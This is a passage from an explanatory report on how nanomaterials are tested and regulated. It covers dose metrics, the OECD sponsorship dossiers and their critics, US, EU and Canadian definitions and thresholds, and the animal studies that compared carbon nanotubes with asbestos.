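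Regulators also want to know whether a substance will build up in living things. To test an ordinary chemical, a chemist shakes it with water and octanol, an oily alcohol that stands in for body fat, and lets the two liquids separate. The concentration in the octanol divided by the concentration in the water is the partition coefficient. A value of 1,000 suggests that the chemical will accumulate in fatty tissue. The method relies on dissolved molecules moving between the liquids until they reach a balance, which insoluble particles do not do. They clump, sink or collect at the boundary between the liquids, and the result may depend on how the chemist shook the flask. Rasmussen and colleagues therefore call the coefficient meaningless for nanoparticles. The usual models of how a chemical spreads through the environment assume the same kind of balance, so they don't work for nanoparticles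 either.

### Which quantity to count as the dose

Even when a dose is delivered perfectly, toxicologists must choose the dose metric, the quantity used to measure it. They normally use mass, but for particles they could also use total surface area or the number of particles, and the choice can reverse the result of a comparison.

A sphere of diameter *d* has a surface of π*d*² and a volume of π*d*³/6. If its density is ρ, its mass is ρπ*d*³/6. Dividing the surface by the mass gives

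surface per gram = 6 / (ρ*d*)

so spheres follow the same rule as the cubes described earlier: a tenth of the width gives ten times the surface per gram. The mass of each particle shrinks with the cube of the diameter, so the same gram contains a thousand times as many of them. For a material with a density of 4 grams per cubic centimetre, close to that of titanium dioxide, a 10-microgram dose works out as follows:

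| | 20 nm particles | 200 nm particles |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 10 micrograms | 10 micrograms |
| Total surface | 7.5 cm² | 0.75 cm² |
| Number of particles | about 600 billion | about 600 million |

Which of two powders appears more toxic can depend on whether the dose is measured by mass, surface area or number of particles. If a laboratory finds that 10 micrograms of the 20 nm powder does as much damage as 50 micrograms of the 200 nm powder, the finer powder is five times as toxic by mass. But the coarser dose has a surface area of only 3.75 square centimetres, half that of the finer dose, so the coarser powder is twice as toxic by surface area. The coarser dose also contains only about 3 billion particles, against 600 billion in the finer dose, so each coarse particle is 200 times as harmful as a fine one.

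The best metric depends on how the particles cause harm. If they damage cells through surface contact, surface area is the natural choice, and comparing by mass will make fine powders look inherently more poisonous. If the particles dissolve and the released metal does the damage, mass may be adequate. Rasmussen and colleagues report that scientists had reached no definitive conclusion by 2025.

Laboratories can measure the mass of a dose fairly easily, but Petersen and colleagues found no standard method for measuring the number or surface area of particles in a test liquid, and the available techniques for counting particles gave substantially different results. OECD guidance on tests in water therefore treats mass as the required measurement and the others as optional. In the United States, the FDA's food safety centre requires the number or surface area for engineered nanomaterials in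 food packaging if consumers may be exposed to them, but the EPA's office for industrial chemicals does not require any specific measurements of dose.

### Eleven materials and 780 studies

The working party launched a practical testing programme in November 2007, before it had published its review of the guidelines. Governments and industry bodies volunteered to sponsor particular materials, and the OECD says it chose materials that were in commercial use or close to it. The original list had 14 materials, 11 of which led to published dossiers: fullerenes, single-walled and multi-walled carbon nanotubes, silver, gold, cerium oxide, titanium dioxide, silicon dioxide, zinc oxide, nanoclays, and dendrimers, which are branching synthetic molecules.

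In the first phase, sponsors had to address more than 50 endpoints (the things that tests measure), ranging from particle size to toxicity in mammals. A second phase would add any tests that a sponsor thought necessary for understanding the hazard. The OECD published the dossiers in 2015. They covered more than 780 studies in about 11,500 pages, 1,752 of them on silver.

In a press release that June, headed "OECD chemical studies show way forward for nanomaterial safety", the OECD announced that its ordinary test guidelines were suitable for nanomaterials in most cases. The dossiers carried a disclaimer that they contained raw data that neither the sponsors nor the working party had evaluated, and that they should not be used as a reference on the safety of any particular nanomaterial.

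Hansen, Hjorth and colleagues (2017) published the first detailed outside review, *A Critical Analysis of the Environmental Dossiers from the OECD Sponsorship Programme*. They examined every study of physical properties, environmental fate and ecotoxicity, and concluded that the evidence did not support the OECD's announcement. Most of the studies had not been designed to check whether a guideline worked. The testers usually applied the guidelines unchanged and reported little or nothing about how they had performed, and Hansen and colleagues wondered whether the OECD had taken the testers' silence as approval. Some testers who did comment were critical. One group concluded that the guideline for measuring how a substance sticks to soil could not be used for the titanium dioxide materials they had tested.

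Many studies also left out the information needed to rule out artefacts. The OECD's own guidance listed 15 things that testers should record, such as how they dispersed the particles and how large the clumps were in the test liquid, but for most materials the studies addressed only four. Testers examined the particles in the test liquid in half of the ecotoxicity studies on nanoclays, a third of those on silver and about a quarter of those on zinc oxide. Only 19% of the silver studies checked whether the particles released ions (dissolved, electrically charged atoms), even though scientists believed that these ions were the main cause of silver's toxicity to wildlife.

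The dossiers did not always describe one consistent material. The dossier on single-walled nanotubes gave physical properties for two products but drew its ecotoxicity results from eight, so for six of them readers could not connect the effects to the tubes' properties. Some of the silicon dioxide studies found effects only at 1,000 milligrams per litre or more, whereas earlier published research had found them below 10. Different particles, clumping or something else could explain the gap, but the dossiers lacked the measurements needed to tell which.

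Hansen and colleagues also counted reliability scores, which run from 1 (reliable without restriction) to 4 (impossible to judge). Only 21% of the studies had a score of 1 and 23% a score of 2. Most of the remaining studies had never received a score, and only about 5% of the total had a 3 (not reliable), so these figures don't show that most of the studies were unreliable. But the scores of 1 and 2 are not very reassuring, because the laboratory that ran the test or the sponsor of the dossier had assigned some of them.

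Three campaign groups, including the environmental group ECOS, reached a harsher verdict after commissioning a study from the Institute of Occupational Medicine in Singapore. ECOS announced the study in *11,500-page OECD dossiers on 11 nanomaterials are of "Little to No Value"* (2017). The institute analysed all the data on the properties and toxicity of fullerenes, single-walled nanotubes and zinc oxide. David Azoulay, a lawyer at one of the groups, said that in most cases it was impossible to tell what material had been tested. The groups wanted stricter legislation, so they had an interest in finding the data poor, but their main complaint matches that of Hansen and colleagues.

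Industry also had an interest in the result. In 2012 the OECD announced a preliminary conclusion that existing methods could determine the safety of nanomaterials, though they might need adapting. Cefic, the European chemical industry's association, took this to mean there was no "nano effect" and argued that Europe needed no new legislation specific to nanomaterials. This does not follow from the OECD's conclusion, because a test can work equally well on a fine powder and a coarse one and still show that the fine one is much more toxic.

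The programme did have some useful results. Rasmussen and colleagues, several of whom work for bodies that helped to run it, say it provided part of the basis for later guidelines. It also led the European Commission's research centre to set up a store of nanomaterials in 2009, so that laboratories in different countries could test samples from a single batch. In its *Evaluation of in vitro methods for human hazard assessment*, the OECD later reviewed the dossiers to see which cell tests had suited nanomaterials and which needed changes. Some of the studies predated the OECD's guidance on what to record, so they could not have followed it.

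Still, the programme was poorly designed for its main purpose. To find out whether a test works, several laboratories have to run it on identical samples, with the same controls, and compare their results. The sponsors mostly ran many different tests once each, which produced many results on materials but much less knowledge about the tests. Hansen and colleagues recommended a follow-on programme that would fund qualified laboratories directly and compare their results.

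### Why agreement was slow, and worth having

The OECD published its first guideline specifically for nanomaterials in 2017, eleven years after it founded the working party. *Regulatory landscape of nanotechnology and nanoplastics from a global perspective* gives the dates of that guideline and of the revised inhalation tests that followed.

| Guideline | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| TG 318 | 2017 | Measures whether particles stay dispersed in water like that found in nature |
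| TG 412 and TG 413, revised | 2018 | Test the effects of inhalation over 28 and 90 days |
| TG 124 | 2022 | Measures surface area per unit of volume |
| TG 125 | 2022 | Measures particle size and the spread of sizes |
| TG 126 | 2023 | Measures how strongly particles repel water |
| TG 127 | 2026 | Measures how readily a powder gives off dust |

Several of these test guidelines address problems described above. The revised inhalation tests measure how much material remains in the lungs, so laboratories no longer have to rely on its concentration in the air. TG 126 provides a substitute for the octanol test. TG 124 and TG 125 are the first OECD guidelines for establishing whether a powder is a nanomaterial.

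Much of the delay comes from a system called mutual acceptance of data. OECD's *The Environment, Health and Safety Programme* (2013) traces it to the 1970s, when thousands of new chemical products entered the world market every year and governments wanted common ways of assessing them. Under the system, regulators in every participating country must accept data from a laboratory that follows an OECD guideline and the OECD's rules on good laboratory practice. They can still draw their own conclusions about the risk, but they cannot make the company repeat the test simply because it took place abroad.

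That saves many animals and a lot of money. David Warheit, who ran the early DuPont experiment with nanotubes in rats, estimates in *Hazard and risk assessment strategies for nanoparticle exposures* (2018) that a single long-term inhalation study can easily cost about $2 million. A company selling in several countries might otherwise have to pay for the same study more than once.

The same commitment makes governments cautious. A country that agrees to a guideline must accept results from laboratories it has never inspected, so its experts want evidence that different laboratories get the same answer and that the answer is relevant to real harm. The OECD adopts guidelines by consensus, so one unconvinced country can delay adoption. For nanomaterials, the experts also had to agree on how to prepare the sample before they could compare anything else. Some of this caution is justified, because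 a flawed guideline would produce the same artefact in every participating country.

Caution explains only part of the delay. Turning a promising laboratory method into a guideline means repeating it in many laboratories and writing up the details. Academic researchers have little reason to do this because it yields few new discoveries, and a company that pays for it also benefits its competitors.

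European governments tried to fill this gap with the Malta Initiative, which began in 2017 during Malta's presidency of the EU's council. *Pre-validation of a reporter gene assay for oxidative stress* lists its participants as 18 European countries, several departments of the European Commission, the European Chemicals Agency and other organisations. They aimed to make legislation enforceable by adapting the OECD guidelines to nanomaterials. The initiative is a voluntary network that worked with EU-funded research projects. One of these, NanoHarmony, gathered existing scientific results and used them to develop OECD guidelines and guidance. The three guidelines of 2022 and 2023 suggest that the pace improved, but the initiative was not solely responsible, because work on some nanomaterial methods had started earlier.

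Progress remained slow in places. In April 2019, the National Law Review reported that the working party had agreed to write extra guidance for three standard tests on algae, water fleas and fish. That guidance was still in print in mid-2025.

Rasmussen and colleagues list other gaps that year. The OECD had adapted its 28-day and 90-day inhalation tests for nanomaterials, but not its long-term one. It had no guideline for tracing where particles go in the body, and several important tests for genetic damage in cells were still unsuitable for nanomaterials. Instruments usually could not distinguish manufactured nanoparticles from the far more numerous natural ones in soil or water. Companies had often not run even the suitable tests that existed. Only four published inhalation studies of carbon nanotubes, covering three types of tube, met OECD standards.

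Some of these gaps have begun to close. In January 2026 the nanotechnology industry's trade association announced that the working party had released a new edition of its guidance on preparing and dosing samples (NIA, 2026). That July the OECD published two more test guidelines (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026). One of them, TG 127, covers dustiness, which helps predict how much powder workers will inhale when they handle it.

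### The dispute over graphene

Graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon first isolated in 2004, shows that a material can be heavily studied and still lack usable safety data. Battery makers want it because it can improve lithium-ion cells. In their 2023 conversation, Fadeel and Sayre discussed two conflicting judgements of the evidence. A study commissioned by the European Chemicals Agency had concluded that the literature already contained plenty of data on graphene and similar materials, but as Sayre understood it, the EPA did not have enough acceptable data to set even a level at which toxicity would become a concern.

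Sayre argued that both could be true only if the published studies did not meet OECD standards. That is probably most of the explanation, but the two bodies may also have been asking different questions. A literature review can describe the kinds of harm reported in hundreds of papers, but a regulator setting a limit needs a reliable estimate of the dose at which harm begins, for a material close enough to the one a company wants to sell.

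Much of the older literature is hard to trust. Warheit describes a review by the toxicologist Harald Krug of more than 10,000 papers published between 2000 and 2014 on the health and biological effects of nanomaterials. Many, if not most, did not describe the particles adequately, so nobody can tell whether their results would apply to another sample with the same name.

Fadeel argued that research on carbon materials already justified some conclusions, above all that different forms behave differently, and he did not think regulators should wait for a complete set of guideline studies. He worried that they would treat all graphene alike, as some had treated all nanotubes. He also thought companies, rather than university laboratories, should do the routine tests that the law requires. Sayre, who advises companies seeking approval, agreed that the forms differ but wanted more OECD-compliant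 animal studies to show by how much. He said people had promised such data 10 or 15 years earlier and delivered little or none.

Regulators can judge published studies individually, including those that departed from a guideline. *SciRAPnano* offers a checklist for cell studies, with 38 criteria for how the work was reported and 19 for how it was done, including whether the researchers checked for interference and measured how much material the cells took up. This could make some good academic research usable, though it cannot make up for missing measurements.

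Sayre also suggested that regulators publish general trends from the confidential studies they hold, as the EPA already does through software that estimates how toxic ordinary chemicals are to aquatic life. He wanted companies to form consortia, with help from regulators, to test related forms of graphene and nanotubes together. He said the OECD had tried much the same with its sponsored programme and should try again now that better methods existed.

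## Chemicals law and the question of what counts as the same substance

Under chemicals law, whether anyone has to test a product for safety often depends on whether it counts as a new substance. Suppose a company that makes a white pigment in 200-nanometre particles starts making it in 20-nanometre particles. If the law treats both powders as the same substance, the company can usually rely on whatever safety data exist for the coarser one. If the finer powder counts as a new substance, a regulator may have to review it before anyone sells it.

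In 2004, the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering recommended that regulators treat every chemical in nanoparticle form as a new substance. Neither the United States nor the European Union did so. American officials kept their existing rule, under which particle size does not make a chemical a new substance. The EU also kept treating the nanoscale and larger forms of a chemical as one substance, but eventually required companies to supply separate data on the nanoscale forms.

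### Molecular identity in American law

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) defines a chemical substance as a substance "of a particular molecular identity". The EPA keeps an Inventory of substances already in commerce, and any substance not on it is new. According to the agency's *TSCA Inventory Status of Nanoscale Substances* (2008), two substances differ if their molecules contain different atoms, or the same atoms connected or arranged differently. Graphite and diamond are therefore different substances, although both are pure carbon, and so are anatase and brookite, two crystal forms of titanium dioxide. Particle size makes no difference, because the EPA regards a particle as a collection of molecules that stay the same however many stick together.

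A company that grinds its anatase from 500 nanometres down to 5 is therefore still making the same substance. The EPA accepted that the finer powder might have different physical and chemical properties, and said that form could matter when it assessed a substance's risks. But the change in size would not trigger a review. The same applies to substances added to the Inventory later. Each listing covers every particle size, so once a coarse powder has been reviewed and listed, a company can make a nanoscale version without another review, even if that version did not exist at the time of the first.

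This was a reasonable reading of the statute, which refers to molecules and does not mention particles, but it was a poor guide to whether anyone had checked a material for safety. When the EPA compiled the first Inventory in the late 1970s, it listed about 62,000 chemicals already on sale, without reviewing them. Many of these counted as "existing" only because companies had been selling them for a long time.

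Carbon nanotubes were harder to classify. They have no coarse version, but a nanotube is in effect a rolled-up sheet of graphite, and graphite was on the Inventory. Some years earlier, the EPA had told one manufacturer that its material was already listed. It later reversed that decision, but other companies may have taken the first reply to cover all nanotubes. On 31 October 2008 the agency stated in a notice, *Toxic Substances Control Act Inventory Status of Carbon Nanotubes* (2008), that it generally considered nanotubes distinct from graphite and the other listed forms of carbon. Anyone who wanted to make or import an unlisted nanotube had to notify the agency at least 90 days beforehand, and the EPA expected to start checking compliance after 1 March 2009. The European Commission had just clarified that nanotubes also had to be registered under EU law, according to 2020 Science's *Resolving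 the carbon nanotube identity crisis* (2008).

### What an American review asks for

The company sends the EPA a premanufacture notice, which identifies the substance and describes its intended uses, expected production volume, by-products, number of workers exposed and method of disposal. The company must include any safety data it already has, but the law sets no minimum list of tests, so a notice may contain no toxicity data. EPA staff then estimate the hazard, often by comparison with similar chemicals. Until 2016 a company could go ahead after 90 days if the agency had not acted. Congress changed the law that year, and the EPA must now reach a decision on the risk before the company can go ahead.

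The EPA has usually allowed nanomaterials, with conditions. According to the agency's *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act*, the main conditions are limits on use, protective equipment for workers, limits on releases to the environment, and in some cases new tests. The agency imposes them through a consent order, which binds the company that sent the notice, or through a significant new use rule, which requires any company to notify the EPA before departing from the approved conditions.

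By March 2015 the agency had identified over 160 nanoscale materials submitted as new chemicals since January 2005, according to EPA (2015). JD Supra, a legal news site, put the total at more than 275 notices by mid-2023. The most recent figure is almost 300, or about 15 notices a year over two decades. It comes from Bergeson and Hutton (2026), *OECD Tour de Table Includes Information on TSCA Developments Regarding Nanomaterials*, which summarizes what the United States told the OECD about the year to May 2025. Six of the notices were still under review, four for multiwalled carbon nanotubes and two for graphene.

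The materials the EPA has reviewed as new chemicals include nanotubes, fullerenes and quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor crystals. The same summary reports that the EPA had received 90 notifications under its 2017 reporting rule, most of them for metals or metal oxides. The rule exempts anything already reviewed as a new chemical. A company making a nanoscale metal oxide in bulk may therefore have had to report only the information it already held, while a start-up with a novel form of carbon had to wait for approval.

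Even the review did not guarantee that anyone tested the material. As Bergeson and Hutton note, the EPA restricts workers' exposure and releases to air and water because it has limited data for assessing nanomaterials. These restrictions can protect people well if companies follow them, but they do not show how hazardous the material is.

### The Commission's view and Parliament's objection

The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, came into force in 2007. Unlike the American law, it requires companies to register both old and new substances, and the amount of safety data they must supply increases with the tonnage. A company that makes or imports at least 1 tonne of a substance a year must submit a registration dossier, and at 10 tonnes it must add a chemical safety report. Treating a nanoscale powder as an existing substance therefore did not exempt it from registration, but it created a risk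 that the dossier would contain data only on the coarse form.

REACH did not mention nanomaterials, but the European Commission argued that the regulation's definition of a substance covered them. The Commission's *Regulatory Aspects of Nanomaterials* (2008) concluded that existing legislation dealt with the risks "to a large extent". A company that began selling a nanoscale form of a registered substance would have to update its dossier with that form's properties, and the European Chemicals Agency could demand more information. The Commission acknowledged that test guidelines might need modifying, but told companies to use the existing ones in the meantime. It also accepted that scientists did not yet know enough to understand all the risks.

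The European Parliament rejected this conclusion in April 2009, by 362 votes to 4. According to its *Regulatory aspects of nanomaterials*, it objected that a law cannot deal with a risk if nobody has the data or methods to assess it. Members asked the Commission to review all relevant legislation within two years, introduce a scientific definition of nanomaterials and publish an inventory of those on the European market. Nanowerk (2009) reported that they also wanted all nanomaterials to count as new substances.

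Parliament was right about the practical problem, since in 2009 the OECD had only just finished its first review of which tests worked on particles. But the resolution was not binding, and the Commission kept its overall view. In its second review, in 2012, the Commission called REACH the "best framework" for nanomaterials and said it expected to modify some of the law's annexes, according to Nanowerk's *Greens, consumer groups rap EU Commission for nanomaterials report* (2012).

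### How the 50 per cent rule works

In 2011 the Commission had meanwhile recommended the definition that Parliament asked for. It covered natural, accidental and manufactured materials. A material qualified if at least 50% of its particles, by number, had one or more external dimensions between 1 and 100 nanometres. Particles stuck together in a larger clump counted individually. Legislators could lower the threshold to between 1% and 50% where there were concerns about health or the environment.

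The Commission revised the definition in 2022. *The Evolution of Nanoparticle Regulation* (Shin, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version covers only solid particles and drops both the flexible threshold and a clause based on surface area, leaving a fixed cut-off of 50%. The definition is a recommendation, so it binds companies only when a particular law adopts it.

Counting particles gives very different results from weighing them. One sphere 1,000 nanometres across weighs as much as 20³, or 8,000, spheres of the same material 50 nanometres across. Consider a sample of 1,000 particles, of which 600 are small and 400 are large:

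| | 50 nm particles | 1,000 nm particles |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 600 | 400 |
| Share of particles | 60% | 40% |
| Mass, if one small particle weighs 1 unit | 600 | 3,200,000 |
| Share of mass | 0.02% | 99.98% |

The powder is a nanomaterial under the EU definition because 60% of its particles are small enough, but a kilogram contains only about a fifth of a gram of nanoparticles. If the manufacturer removed slightly more than a third of them, roughly 0.06 grams, the rest of the kilogram would no longer be a nanomaterial.

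More generally, if a fraction *f* of the particles have diameter *d* and the rest have diameter *D*, the small ones make up this share of the mass:

*f d*³ / (*f d*³ + (1 − *f*) *D*³)

A count by number detects fine particles that a measurement by mass would miss when a few heavy particles make up most of the mass. But it does not measure hazard. In this example, the small particles account for less than 0.4% even of the total surface area.

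Counting is also difficult in practice. A laboratory has to identify each particle within a clump and decide which dimension to measure. Rasmussen and colleagues point out that the same powder of irregular particles can fall inside or outside the definition depending on whether the laboratory uses each particle's narrowest width, its longest width or the diameter of a circle of equal area.

### The Board of Appeal rulings and the nanoform rules

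In 2008 the Commission assumed that the chemicals agency could obtain whatever data it needed on nanoscale forms. In 2017 the agency's Board of Appeal, an independent panel that hears companies' challenges to the agency's decisions, issued two sets of rulings showing that REACH gave the agency less power than the Commission had assumed.

The first, in March, concerned titanium dioxide. Producers had registered it as one broad substance, and the agency had ordered them to describe the crystal forms, nanoforms and surface treatments that their registration covered. The Board annulled the order. REACH did not then mention nanoforms, and the Board found that the agency could not require companies to describe them as part of a substance's identity.

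In June the Board ruled on synthetic amorphous silica, a powder used in products from tyres to toothpaste. The agency had asked producers for details of the individual forms and their uses, toxicity data on surface-treated forms, and a 90-day inhalation study. The Board upheld the demand for the inhalation study but annulled much of the rest. This case arose from a substance evaluation, a procedure for investigating a suspected risk, and the agency had to show grounds for its suspicion beyond the fact that the particles were nanoscale.

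Neither ruling found the material safe. The rulings left the agency needing evidence of a possible risk before it could demand some of the data that might reveal one. They also undermined the Commission's claim that existing law was adequate.

The Commission adopted amendments to the annexes in December 2018, six years after saying it expected to make them, and they applied from 1 January 2020. They define a nanoform using the 50% rule of 2011. A registrant must now describe each nanoform of its substance by particle size, shape, surface treatment and surface area, and the safety data in the dossier must cover the nanoforms as well as the coarse form. To limit testing, companies may group similar nanoforms into a set and assess them together. Rasmussen and colleagues explain that companies may do this only if they can show that a joint assessment of hazard, exposure and risk is valid for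 every form in the set.

The amendments did not lower the 1-tonne threshold, although the Commission had said in 2008 that it might need changing. A firm that makes 500 kilograms of nanotubes a year, and no other form of the substance, still does not have to register them. France's register, by contrast, starts at 100 grams.

Companies were slow to comply with the new requirements. By early 2020 the agency had received nanoform data on far fewer substances than it expected from the national registers. Some companies may have been waiting to see whether anyone would enforce the rules. Others had a better reason, because the law required data on particle size and surface area from January 2020, but the OECD did not publish its guidelines for measuring them until 2022. The number of updated dossiers is also an imperfect measure of compliance, since a company can submit a dossier that describes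 its particles badly, as many did in the French register. The main improvement was that the agency now had the legal power to demand nanoform data missing from a dossier without first showing that the material might be dangerous.

### Canada's lower threshold

Canada still had the same basic problem in 2026. Its list of existing substances identifies more than 28,000 entries by registry numbers, which record chemical composition but do not distinguish a nanoscale form from a coarse one. In March of that year, Environment and Climate Change Canada and Health Canada published their *Framework for the risk assessment of manufactured nanomaterials* (2026), which acknowledges that past assessments of existing substances had not specifically considered the risks of their nanoscale forms.

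The framework sets out how officials should fill that gap, but it places no new legal duties on companies. Assessors are to identify each form by its size distribution, shape and surface chemistry, and may reach different conclusions about two forms with the same registry number. If they do not know which forms of an existing nanomaterial are on sale in Canada, they consider all the variants described in published research. Bergeson and Hutton (2025) report in *OECD Tour de Table Includes Information on International Developments Regarding Nanomaterials* that Canada had already begun assessing the nanoscale zinc oxide and titanium dioxide on the market.

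Under the framework, officials assess a substance as a nanomaterial if at least 10% of its particles by number are nanoscale. If no count is available, they use a threshold of 1% by mass, the same percentage as in the American reporting rule. The powder in the example above shows how much the choice matters:

| Rule | Threshold | The example powder | Meets the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU definition | 50% by number | 60% | Yes |
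| Canada, particle count available | 10% by number | 60% | Yes |
| Canada, no particle count | 1% by mass | 0.02% | No |
| US reporting rule | 1% by mass | 0.02% | No |

This powder counts as a nanomaterial for a Canadian importer that has counted its particles, but not for one that has measured only their mass. The small particles would reach 1% of the mass only if they made up almost 99% of the particles.

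Producers of carbon black and silica were among those who commented on the draft. The Government of Canada's *Summary of public comments received on the draft framework* records requests to raise the threshold to the EU's 50% or remove it, and to explain the science behind 10%. The government replied that it had chosen its thresholds to capture intentionally manufactured nanomaterials and exclude nanoscale impurities, but it gave no toxicological reason for 10%. The 10% rule may not achieve its purpose either. In a powder of 1,000-nanometre particles, 50-nanometre dust would reach 10% by number at only about one part in 72,000 of the mass, an amount that could easily be an accident of manufacture.

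### A broad definition or a targeted one

Critics of a broad definition can cite Rasmussen and colleagues, who conclude that nanoscale size is the only property all nanomaterials share and that size alone does not indicate hazard. In a conversation with Sayre, Fadeel called it somewhat circular to say that a nanomaterial is nano-sized, and suggested that the definition of newer "advanced" materials should take safety into account from the start. He also noted that some nanotubes are short and tangled while others are long and rigid, and that the body handles them very differently. A rule aimed at long, rigid, durable fibres would direct testing to the ones most likely to cause harm.

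A broad definition also covers powders that industry has used for decades. Carbon black and silica mostly occur as clumps larger than 100 nanometres, but the EU and Canada look at the smaller particles inside. Companies told the Canadian government that these clumps do not break down into their original particles. The government replied that whether they do depends on conditions in the body or the environment. Industry also cited studies it had sponsored, which found one substance no more toxic in nanoscale form than in its ordinary form. These included short-term oral and inhalation tests, which cannot rule out damage from years of breathing the dust.

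A targeted definition requires somebody to know already which properties are harmful and which materials have them. In 2009, when toxicologists had only a handful of good inhalation studies, a rule limited to proven hazards would have covered very little. The silica ruling shows the effect of such a requirement, since the agency could not obtain some of the data without first showing grounds for concern. The American reporting rule covers only materials with "unique and novel properties", so a company has to judge whether its own product qualifies, and it may have little reason to look hard for unusual behaviour. An inspector can at least measure particle size independently, despite the disagreements about method.

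Much of the dispute goes away if the law uses different criteria for different duties. Declaring that a powder contains nanoparticles and describing their size, shape and coating costs relatively little, so a broad definition is reasonable there, even if it includes many harmless materials. A long-term animal study costs far more and should depend on signs of danger, such as a rigid fibrous shape, slow dissolution in the lungs or heavy exposure of workers. Regulators have partly adopted this approach. The EU lets companies assess similar nanoforms together, and the Canadian government says it may use unique and novel properties to decide which existing nanomaterials to assess first. Such a system still needs enough good studies to show which properties matter, and for carbon nanotubes those studies were slow to arrive.

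## Carbon nanotubes: an early warning from asbestos

In 2002, Mark Wiesner asked American officials whether carbon nanotubes would be the next asbestos. Nobody had tested whether nanotubes caused cancer, and he was worried because of their shape. Nanotubes are therefore a good test of whether toxicologists can predict a hazard from a material's shape before anyone knows how companies will use it.

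Single-walled nanotubes are made of one rolled-up sheet of carbon and are 1 to 3 nanometres across. Multi-walled nanotubes are made of several cylinders, one inside another, and are 10 to 200 nanometres across. Both kinds can be several micrometres long (a micrometre is 1,000 nanometres), and some reach tens of micrometres. Tubes with few walls bend and tangle into balls, while tubes with many walls stay straight and stiff, like needles. Companies sell both as "carbon nanotubes", and much of the dispute over their safety is about how far they should be treated alike.

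### The fibre hypothesis

In 1972 the American pathologist Mearl Stanton proposed that durable fibres cause cancer "simply because they are fibers", whatever their chemistry. By 1981 he had tested 72 fibrous materials by placing them against the lining of rats' lungs. The most dangerous fibres were longer than about 8 micrometres and thinner than 0.25.

*A Review of the Carcinogenic Potential of … Multi-Walled Carbon Nanotubes in the Lung* (Ahmed, Naiki-Ito and colleagues, 2025) describes two later studies that supported him. In 1986 researchers had rats breathe either long or short fibres of the same type of asbestos. The long fibres caused lung tumours and two cases of mesothelioma, a cancer of the membrane that lines the chest and abdomen, while the short ones caused neither. In 1989 another team compared lung tissue from 78 people who had died of mesothelioma with tissue from 78 who had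 died of other causes. The risk of mesothelioma rose with the concentration of asbestos fibres longer than 8 micrometres in the lungs.

The usual explanation involves macrophages, the scavenger cells that clear dust from the lungs by swallowing it. A macrophage is about 10 to 20 micrometres across, so it cannot enclose a much longer fibre. During its continued attempts, it leaks substances that inflame and damage the surrounding tissue. Some fibres also move through the lung into the narrow space between the two layers of its lining. Fluid draining through small pores in the outer layer carries short fibres out, but long fibres get stuck at the pores. Human mesothelioma generally develops on this outer layer.

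On this account, a fibre is dangerous if it is thin enough to reach the deep lung, too long for a macrophage to swallow, stiff enough to stay straight, and durable enough not to dissolve. Multi-walled nanotubes looked likely to meet all four conditions, except for tangled ones, which form compact clumps.

### The mouse experiments of 2008

Poland, Duffin, Kinloch and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Carbon nanotubes introduced into the abdominal cavity of mice show asbestos-like pathogenicity*. They injected each mouse with 50 micrograms of material and examined the lining of the abdomen, which is the same kind of tissue as the lining of the chest. According to the 2009 review *Mesothelioma*, they used two samples of long, thick multi-walled tubes, two of thin tubes that were short or tangled, long and short asbestos, and carbon black. In one of the long samples, 84% of the tubes were longer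 than 15 micrometres.

Within a week, the long tubes caused inflammation and scar-like lesions similar to those from long asbestos. The short and tangled tubes, short asbestos and carbon black did not, so neither carbon nor the asbestos mineral alone could explain the damage. But this was a pilot study, and a week is far too short for cancer to develop.

In *Induction of mesothelioma in p53+/− mouse by intraperitoneal application of multi-wall carbon nanotube* (2008), the Japanese researchers Takagi, Hirose and colleagues tested directly for cancer, using mice with only one working copy of p53, a gene that suppresses tumours. Each mouse received 3 milligrams of fullerenes, blue asbestos, or MWCNT-7, a thick, straight nanotube made by the Japanese company Mitsui. Within 25 weeks, 14 of 16 mice given nanotubes and 14 of 18 given asbestos had developed mesothelioma, but none of those given fullerenes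 had. The team called for good control of worker and consumer exposure until scientists had fully assessed the nanotubes.

Annette Santamaria, a toxicologist at the consultancy ENVIRON, objected that the researchers had injected the tubes into the abdomen, whereas people would inhale them, and that this strain of mouse is prone to tumours. Other critics thought the dose absurdly high. Scaled by body weight, 3 milligrams in a 25-gram mouse corresponds to more than 8 grams in an adult human. An injection also delivers the whole dose at once and bypasses the nose, the airways and the lung's clearance system. The experiment could therefore identify a hazard but could not show how likely workers were to get cancer from breathing nanotubes.

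Later injection studies answered most of the other objections. Takagi, Hirose and colleagues tested much smaller doses in *Dose-dependent mesothelioma induction by intraperitoneal administration of multi-wall carbon nanotubes* (2012), and 5 of 20 mice developed mesothelioma even at 3 micrograms, a thousandth of the original amount. Sakamoto and colleagues had already found it in 6 of 7 ordinary rats, so the effect did not depend on the sensitive mice.

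In *The carcinogenic effect of various multi-walled carbon nanotubes (MWCNTs) after intraperitoneal injection* (2014), Rittinghausen, Hackbarth and colleagues reported an experiment on 500 rats. Four kinds of straight nanotube caused mesothelioma in 40% to 98% of the animals, depending on the tube and dose, compared with one of 50 untreated rats. They noted that earlier injection tests on durable dusts made of grains rather than fibres had always been negative, which is evidence against the possibility that any durable dust would cause tumours at a high enough dose.

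The most direct evidence on shape came from a 2018 experiment by Sakamoto's team, which injected rats with seven kinds of nanotube at the same dose. All 51 rats given straight tubes developed mesothelioma. Only 2 of the 41 given tangled tubes did, and the researchers judged those two cases spontaneous.

### What happened when animals inhaled nanotubes

The objection about the route of exposure took longer to answer. In 2013 Murphy and colleagues placed 25 micrograms of nanotubes at the back of mice's throats, so that the animals breathed them in. Six weeks later the long tubes had caused inflammation and scarring on the outer lining of the chest, but the short and tangled ones had not. Long tubes could evidently damage this lining without being injected.

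The following year Sargent and colleagues injected some mice with a chemical that starts tumours, then had half of them breathe MWCNT-7 for three weeks. Lung tumours developed in 52% of the mice given only the chemical and 90% of those given both. The nanotubes alone made little difference, with tumours in 27% of those mice and 23% of mice given neither. This suggested that the nanotubes promoted cancers that something else had started, at least after such a short exposure.

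Kasai, Umeda and colleagues (2016) then published a two-year study, *Lung carcinogenicity of inhaled multi-walled carbon nanotube in rats*. They exposed rats to MWCNT-7 for six hours a day, five days a week, in chambers where most of the tubes floated as single straight fibres. The table gives the number of rats with lung carcinomas, out of 50 in each group.

| Concentration in air (micrograms per cubic metre) | Males | Females |
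|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 8 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 11 | 8 |

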